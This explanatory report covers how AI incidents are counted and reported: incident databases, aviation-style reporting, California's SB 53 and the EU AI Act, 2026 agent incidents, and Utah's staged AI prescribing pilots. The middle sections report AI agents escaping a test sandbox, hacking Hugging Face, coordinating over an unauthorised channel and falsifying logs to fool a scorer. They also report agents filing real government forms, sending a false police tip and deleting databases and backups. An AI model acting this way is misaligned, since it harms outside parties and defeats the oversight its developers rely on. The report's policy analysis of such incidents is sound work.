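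Take two invented lists for the same year, one with 360 incidents and the other with 200, of which 60 appear on both. The first list contains 60 of the 200 incidents on the second, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 360 ÷ 0.30 = 1,200. As a formula, with n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the number of shared cases:

N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m = (360 × 200) ÷ 60 = 1,200.

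Together the lists contain 360 + 200 − 60 = 500 different incidents, so the estimate implies that both missed another 700.

The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor don't meet this condition, because both depend on the press and, according to Mengesha and colleagues, probably share many of the same sources. Suppose that 12,000 incidents happened and journalists covered 1,200 of them. If each list were a separate random sample of the covered incidents, about 60 would appear on both, and the estimate would again be 1,200. That would be correct for incidents in the news but would leave out the 10,800 that journalists didn't cover.

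The estimate may be too low even for incidents in the news. Both lists are likely to include sensational cases and miss obscure ones, which makes them overlap more than they would by chance. If the lists shared 100 cases instead of 60, the estimate would fall to 720.

Poor matching causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If an analyst recognised only 40 of the 60 shared cases because the two lists gave them different titles, the estimate would rise to 1,800. An analyst using the real databases would first have to merge the OECD's duplicates, remove its general articles and apply a single definition to both lists. It would be better still to compare a press-based list with one that doesn't depend on journalists, such as hospital records, complaints to a consumer agency or insurance claims.

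### Kinds of failure and rates of failure

California offers a rare chance to check a press-based record against a compulsory one, because companies testing driverless cars there must report every collision to the state within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these reports with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 means no such relationship. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

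Some mismatch is expected because many of the collisions reported to the state are minor and the database includes incidents from outside California. But the two records sometimes moved in opposite directions. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the company suspended its service. Its collisions fell almost to zero, while the database's measure of driverless-car incidents rose over the following six months because the press paid more attention.

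Incident databases can show how AI systems can fail, but not how often. Among the entries from February to April 2026, Atherton picked out a cluster of failures by AI agents. A coding agent reportedly deleted a company's working database, along with the snapshots that could have restored it. Another reportedly erased a user's entire drive while trying to clear a temporary folder. A manager giving an agent permission to delete files can learn from these cases to keep backups where the agent can't reach them.

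Collecting cases from many countries can also reveal a pattern that no local newspaper would see. The entries from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria all describe fake videos in which well-known local people, several of them doctors, appear to recommend medical products.

The databases are less useful for learning why systems fail, because news reports seldom include the technical details. The AI Incident Database began recording official responses from the companies involved, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 of its incidents, finds very few such responses. Paeth and colleagues expect some facts to remain unavailable even where the law requires reports, because companies may not keep the necessary logs.

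Readers can easily mistake an editor's description of a pattern for a measurement. In early 2026 the database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The entries show that criminals in many places use deepfakes, but measuring how common the fraud is would require surveying potential victims or counting cases in bank records.

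### Forecasting incidents

Incident forecasting is established in aviation and epidemiology, but Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage. The most modest kind of forecast, nowcasting, estimates how many incidents have already happened but are not yet in the database. If past experience suggests that only half of a month's incidents are in the database three months later, an analyst doubles that month's count. This works only while recording delays stay roughly constant. A burst of research like Atherton's on Kosovo changes them, and so would a new reporting law. McGregor told a workshop in May 2026 that nowcasting AI incidents is possible, "but also super hard".

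Predicting future months is harder still. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* forecasts driverless-car incidents for the year after February 2025, using a standard statistical model of the monthly counts. The model predicts 0.8 incidents in every month, with a 95% range from −0.9 to 2.5. This type of model suits such small counts poorly, because its range can include negative numbers of incidents. The prediction is also close to the long-run average, so the model adds little to what a reader could work out by hand. It does not account for how many more miles the cars would drive.

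If recorded incidents kept growing by 55% a year, the database would have about 3,300 for 2030, nine times as many as for 2025. But growth between two years may not continue for another five, and a small team of editors might not be able to process so many cases. Journalists may also lose interest in deepfake scams as they become routine, so the count could level off while the number of victims kept rising. The projection might help the database's managers decide how many editors to hire, but a regulator estimating future harm would also need forecasts of AI use and failure rates.

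## Which failures must be reported, and do the reports arrive?

Journalists and volunteers can record only the failures they hear about. Governments can go further by requiring companies to report failures, or by protecting people who report them voluntarily. Governments have done both in aviation for half a century, and people designing rules for AI often use aviation as a model.

### How aviation learns from near misses

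In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood the approach instructions. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), began asking pilots to report their mistakes. Many hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over and set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA doesn't regulate pilots and can't punish them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it accounts of errors and near misses. Experienced analysts read the reports and sometimes phone the reporter for details. They remove anything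 that could identify the people involved before adding the reports to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

The FAA does not use a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it still records the violation but waives the fine or suspension, as long as the person reported it to NASA within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

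A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It looks for the probable cause and recommends changes, but doesn't decide who was at fault or who should pay. People suing an airline can't use the Board's report on the cause as evidence, though they can use the facts it collected. Witnesses therefore have less reason to withhold information. Being separate from the FAA also leaves the Board free to criticise it.

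ASRS can show that a chart confuses pilots, but not how often, because reporting is voluntary. The promise of leniency also affects which reports arrive, because a pilot who suspects the FAA has noticed a mistake has more reason to write to NASA than one who is sure nobody saw it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons for AI from nine safety-critical industries. It counts near misses as incidents, and it treats whether reports should go to a regulator or to an agency without regulatory powers as a basic design question. Lawmakers writing rules for AI have mostly left out near misses and directed reports to regulators or emergency officials.

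### What AI developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists four kinds:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
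2. a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour.

For the last kind, the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the other three kinds require actual harm. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition.

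The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". A separate duty requires the same of providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act defines a serious incident as death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

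| | California | New York and Illinois | EU: most powerful general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois: a state agency | The European Commission's AI Office | National authorities |
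| Must the developer tell the public? | No | No | No | No |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

The EU's reporting deadline for general-purpose models is vague, but developers who sign a voluntary code of practice promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Few reports are likely under those rules before they apply.

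California requires a report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's own internal use of the model. New York will require the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither state asks how much the developer had used the model or which safeguards were running, so officials couldn't calculate a failure rate even if every developer complied fully.

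These laws don't cover most AI failures. An online shop's agent could underpay thousands of refunds, and probably neither the shop nor the model's developer would have to report it.

Some older US laws can also apply. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed. But a developer that finds alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if nobody loses money or data.

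### Guidance, pledges and bills in Washington

In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. The companies committed to four layers of controls and audits, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). In October, the White House's new task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for doing so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). But at the end of November, there was still no federal law that clearly required companies to report escapes by their agents, according to *AI Goes Off Script*.

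Three federal agencies also published guidance in October for companies that train or test advanced agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach the limits its operator set. Such an event counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

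This definition is much closer to aviation practice than the state laws, because it covers failures before anyone gets hurt. It leaves out actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads. An investigator therefore has to establish the cause before classifying an event. A refund agent that overpays and breaks the shop's limits on its own initiative may have caused a control incident, but if a customer's hidden message tricked it into overpaying, the event was an attack. The agencies have not yet produced a severity scale, so companies must decide which actions are "significant".

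The guidance also recommends that companies preserve evidence, keep logs that agents can't alter, work out the root cause, and notify the government and the people affected. All ten of its practices are voluntary.

Congress has been considering compulsory rules. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes an early version of one bill, the FRONTIER Act, which combined incident reporting with independent audits and emergency powers. That version would have overridden some state law, but the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place. Merken and Scarcella mention another proposal that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

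### How long the news took in 2026

The clearest test of these arrangements is a series of incidents in which agents acted outside their limits. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the core of the attack lasted from July 8 to 13. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. An internal alert followed on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It disclosed this publicly on July 21.

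An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) dates the breach to June and the notice to the government to September. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

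Anthropic disclosed two incidents in October. In the first, a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form couldn't load the copy, so it found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. In the second, another model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer gives the dates of both cases.

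| Case | Event | Developer discovers it | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 8–13 | July 19–20 | Public statement on July 21 |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | June | About a month before notice | September |
| Anthropic and the visa forms | May and August | By October | Public disclosure in October |
| Anthropic and the police tip | July | Late September | Early October |

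In a fifth case, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

These delays have different causes, and a legal deadline would shorten only some of them. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident. In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before discovery, so even a deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have changed little. Better monitoring at Anthropic would have helped the police much more. In the Medicare case, a deadline of a few days could have saved several weeks. A deadline that starts at discovery may also give companies a reason to look less hard for incidents, unless someone checks their monitoring.

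None of these cases became public because of a compulsory report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, finds that the public learned of recent incidents from voluntary company disclosures, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. Hugging Face had its own security staff and noticed the intrusion within days. A smaller victim might never have noticed, or might have blamed an ordinary criminal. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

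### Below California's threshold

On August 10 Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that a spokesperson said the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Since the attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, only the fourth kind of critical safety incident could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interpreted the law as excluding the sort of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That interpretation seems too broad, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena think this part of the definition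 was arguably met.

The other parts are harder to satisfy. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to complete the task. Independent investigators reported on August 26 that agents had tried to falsify the logs of their own actions and had sometimes succeeded on a small scale. That looks like deception, but the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automated scorer, so a lawyer could dispute whether they subverted OpenAI's monitoring. It is also hard to show that the attack demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

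The state reached its conclusion more than two weeks before this evidence came out. Under SB 53, the duty to report depends on facts that officials may learn only from a report or an investigation. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on features easier to see at the start, such as an unexpected event, a security failure or a sign of advanced ability in a dangerous field. Deception would still trigger a report but would no longer be necessary for one.

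A lower threshold would produce more reports, many of them about minor events, and somebody would have to sort through them. Arnold and Llerena reply that a brief notice takes little effort, so the law can require one in a wide range of cases and save detailed reports for the serious ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, lists the sorting of incident information among the early decisions that will shape California's system for years. It also concludes that the state needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

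California may change its rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now wants a stronger version of it. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible legislative committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

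### Europe asks for more

The EU did receive a report from OpenAI about Hugging Face, but the AI Office judged it insufficient. In October the office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

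In early December a spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, though several news reports called this an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the hack. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that it did, but that similar incidents in the future may not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, because the attack caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or other harm that clearly fits the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance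 isn't binding. The Act also exempts research, and both companies were testing models internally when the incidents happened. Stanciuc says the Commission might still treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during that research.

The uncertainty has already affected reporting. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

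The EU's power to ask further questions may matter more for building a track record than the exact wording of its threshold. A company's first report will often be incomplete because the company is still investigating. The AI Office can demand the missing details and fine a company that breaks the rules. The US agencies behind the October guidance can only invite developers to share information.

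### Outside investigators at OpenAI

OpenAI also let in three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit AI safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. When the investigators complained that the first material was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided more.

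They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that around 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. A record that treats each agent's run as an independent trial would badly misrepresent a failure like this.

The investigation also corrected OpenAI's first public account, which said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. A developer who believed the first account might focus on hiding the answers and leave the more important weakness in place.

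OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, although the activities leading up to the breach had begun in May. It also excluded earlier incidents during training, its own investigation, and its plans to prevent another breach. The investigators therefore couldn't say what the company had known before the attack or whether it should have acted sooner. In a separate report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but the report omits the instructions that the company gave the agents, according to Forlini.

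OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where the text says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

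These limits don't invalidate the findings about how the agents behaved, since the investigators had far better evidence than any outsider had before. But the National Transportation Safety Board doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash, and the airline can't put its own management out of scope. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a similar independent agency for AI that would combine compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public.

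### Proposed repairs

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, most of which respond directly to what went wrong in 2026:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to whoever runs it.
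5. Specify what data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by testing safe harbours, which limit the legal risk of reporting.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation matters because developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The fourth would help victims such as Hugging Face, which didn't know for days whose agents had attacked it. The fifth would make all the others more workable, because investigators can't reconstruct an incident without logs.

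None of the seven asks developers to report exposure, so the authorities still couldn't tell whether failures were becoming more frequent per task. Adding one number to each periodic report, such as the number of hours agents ran with internet access, would partly solve this. Developers may regard such figures as trade secrets. OpenAI removed some quantitative details from the investigators' report to protect its intellectual property.

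### Legal exposure and safe harbours

A useful report explains what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. As Hoefer notes, a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. OpenAI faces this legal risk because California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to report late and write as little as the law allows. Compulsory reporting doesn't remove this incentive if a short, vague statement is enough to comply.

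Safe harbours are the usual response. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would protect developers from legal liability for taking part in a reporting system, but would punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that nobody suffers for finding and disclosing a problem.

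Aviation shows that such protection can work, but the comparison has limits. ASRS protects mainly individuals, who have little to gain from their mistakes and may lose their careers by admitting them. An AI developer is a company that may have saved time or money by testing without adequate containment. Anonymity is also harder to provide. A report to NASA could have come from any of hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the details of an incident may be enough to identify the company responsible.

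The case for protection is strongest for near misses, where there is no victim to compensate. Once an incident has harmed someone, a broad safe harbour could leave that person without a remedy. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but let victims sue using logs and other evidence, much as US law treats the Safety Board's accident reports. It could also sensibly borrow conditions from aviation, such as a short deadline and no protection for deliberate violations. Nobody has tried such a scheme with frontier developers, which is presumably why GovAI recommends a pilot.

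California already offers confidentiality, though not immunity. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file reports. The state's public records law doesn't apply to critical safety incident reports, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it reviews. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the office applies the same threshold as it did in August, the summary could omit the Hugging Face attack and every other case described here. A total of zero would then mean only that the office had reviewed no event that met the legal definition.

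## How does staged deployment produce evidence?

Staged deployment means giving a system more users, tasks or autonomy in steps, with each step depending on results from the last. It can supply both the number of failures and the amount of use that produced them, because an operator who decides how much use to allow knows that amount from the first day. Reporting laws collect failures after they happen, usually without the amount of use.

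Suppose the online shop introduces its refund agent by letting it decide 1,000 refunds of up to $50 each, with staff checking every one. Even if the agent pays out on every claim it should refuse, the shop can lose no more than $50,000. The owner writes down a rule before starting, because an owner who sees three mistakes without one can nearly always find a reason not to count two of them. If staff find at most one wrong refund, the agent moves on to 10,000 refunds. If they find two or three, it stays at the present level for another 1,000. If they find more, the shop withdraws it.

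Releasing the agent to everyone at once would produce evidence faster, but it would put the most customers at risk when the shop knows least about the agent.

### Building confidence one period at a time

A thousand correct refunds can't show that the agent will work for years, but the owner only has to decide about the next stage. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument about aircraft. An aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights before certification, but its whole fleet may eventually make 100 million or more, and no regulator could predict the safety of them all from the tests. But the regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction about the next six, with a larger fleet.

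Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed this idea for driverless cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. Salako and Muhammad explain that the method uses conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest justifiable chance of operating without failure over a limited future period, called the "confidence horizon". Early restrictions limit the risk while safe operation improves the predictions.

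A simple version shows how this works. Let p be the owner's initial confidence that the agent is free of some serious fault, such as paying the same claim twice. If the fault is present, it causes a failure with probability q on each refund. After r refunds without a failure, the chance that the next n will also be free of failures is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(r + n)] ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r].

Nobody knows q, so a cautious owner uses the value that gives the lowest answer. A very large q would already have caused a failure, and a very small one would probably not cause a failure in the next stage either. The worst case lies in between. It gives these minimum chances of completing the next stage without a failure:

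| Length of the next stage | If initially 90% confident | If initially 50% confident |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the record so far | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Equal to the record so far | 97.4% | 83% |
| Ten times the record so far | 92.7% | 60% |

An owner's confidence in the next stage depends on how large that stage is relative to the record so far. Suppose an owner starts out 90% confident that the system never makes refund errors. After 1,000 refunds without an error, the owner can be at least 99.6% confident that the next 100 will also be free of errors, but that minimum falls to 92.7% for the next 10,000. If each stage is as long as all the use before it, the minimum stays at 97.4% however long the record grows. To raise it, the owner has to expand more slowly.

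The calculation rests on several assumptions:

1. The owner has good grounds for the initial confidence. At 50%, the guarantees are much weaker.
2. One use doesn't affect the chance of failure in another.
3. The agent and the conditions of use stay the same from stage to stage.
4. Somebody notices every failure that matters.

Evidence from one stage may not fully apply to the next, because the purpose of a new stage is often to reach different people or harder tasks. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a driverless car's record in one setting should count in another. In its example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in the new setting than in the old one. The car then completes 200 scenarios in the new setting without a failure, which justifies at least 84.4% confidence that it meets its target. Adding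 1,000 scenarios without a failure from the old setting raises this to about 89.9%. More experience in the old setting hardly helps after that, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how far it can raise confidence.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has tried staged deployment in medicine, where a wrong answer can injure someone. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that enforces a state rule can together suspend that rule for one company for a limited time to find out whether it should change. On October 5, 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system writes new prescriptions for adults with mild or moderate acne. Patients answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces. The system can choose only from approved topical treatments.

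ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In a second stage of 500 patients, the AI system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, so it could end at about the 600th patient rather than the 500th.

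If physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 clean cases, the bound would be 0.6%. These bounds are useful for common mistakes, such as choosing too strong a cream, but much less useful for rare ones. If the system caused a serious reaction in one patient in 2,000, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none among the first 500.

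Even a complete review could miss some harms. A physician who sees the same photographs and answers as the AI system may make the same mistake, for example by taking another skin disease for acne. A patient may not know that she is pregnant, and pregnancy should exclude her from the programme. Damage may also appear months after the reviewer approves the prescription. An error rate based on physicians' opinions therefore measures disagreement with the AI system, and measuring harm requires following up with patients. Nolla asks patients to check in every week, which should reveal irritation and ineffective treatments, at least among those who keep answering.

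The final stage combines the most use with the least checking. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this stage as a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases, plus a review of every reported harm or disagreement. If a fault affects ten patients and none of them reports a problem, a random 10% audit has about a 35% chance of missing all ten.

### What the system has to achieve

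In the first stage, the state requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription, according to the same page. A pilot can apply to move to the next stage only if the AI system has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and has never missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block the prescription.

If the state applied the 95% test to a single batch of 100 cases, a system with a true agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of passing. A system with a true rate of 96% would fail about one time in five. Hundreds of cases would distinguish the two more reliably, which is a reason not to treat the 100th patient as an automatic cutoff.

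Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations before the launch. The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases and described the pilot as "just a chance to do it live". If those results are right, the system is likely to pass. The pilot would then be most useful for checking what the earlier cases couldn't, such as whether patients answer honestly when a real prescription depends on it and whether they get better.

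Utah also has a rule for returning the AI system to an earlier stage. A company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The system then stops prescribing alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. This is the clearest stopping rule in the programme, but it still depends on somebody recognising that the prescription caused the harm.

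### Results from the renewal pilot

Nolla's pilot is only two months old, so most of the evidence comes from Doctronic's earlier pilot. Doctronic signed its agreement with Utah in October 2025 and started in January 2026. Its AI system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including blood thinners and antidepressants. A third company, Legion Health, renews prescriptions for a narrower range of psychiatric medicines, under rules that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has summarised.

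| | Nolla | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | New acne prescriptions | Renewals, about 190 medicines | Renewals, psychiatric medicines |
| Physicians check before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients* | First 250 requests |
| Physicians check all cases afterwards | About 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Later checks | Samples | 5–10% each month | Monthly random sample |
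| Agreement needed | At least 95% | No number in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% |

*Later changed to 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines.

In May the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In total, one physician or the other approved 97% of the recommendations.

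The second figure looks better partly because the second physician reviewed only the cases to which the first had objected. This review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the AI system and the first physician both missed an interaction between two drugs, no one checked the case again. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small.

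Physicians often disagree with one another, so an agreement score below 100% doesn't mean the AI system was wrong in all the remaining cases. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, State of Utah officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI system as often as they agreed with each other. They also rated the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild. An independent evaluation now under way should show whether other physicians reach the same conclusions.

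The system sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who found the caution excessive in 31% of them. The state welcomed the caution, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes officials as saying they "aren't rushing" to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Tuning might help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but it could also let through some cases that needed a physician, and the earlier agreement rate wouldn't show how many.

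After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. This is weak evidence about the AI system acting alone, because a physician still had to authorise every renewal. Outside testers who tried to defeat the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later stages. Without those measurements, the state can't tell how much risk would be worth accepting.

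### Who could stop the pilots

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. Its members argued that each prescription renewal requires a new judgment about doses, side effects and whether the medicine still works. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

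The objection concerns information as much as skill, because the reviewing physicians judged each case from what the AI system had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new ulcer, the AI system and the physician could agree and both be wrong. The state has since listed better use of health records among its improvements to the pilot.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied the next day that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the system would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next stage. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory. The board and the office have since formed a joint working group.

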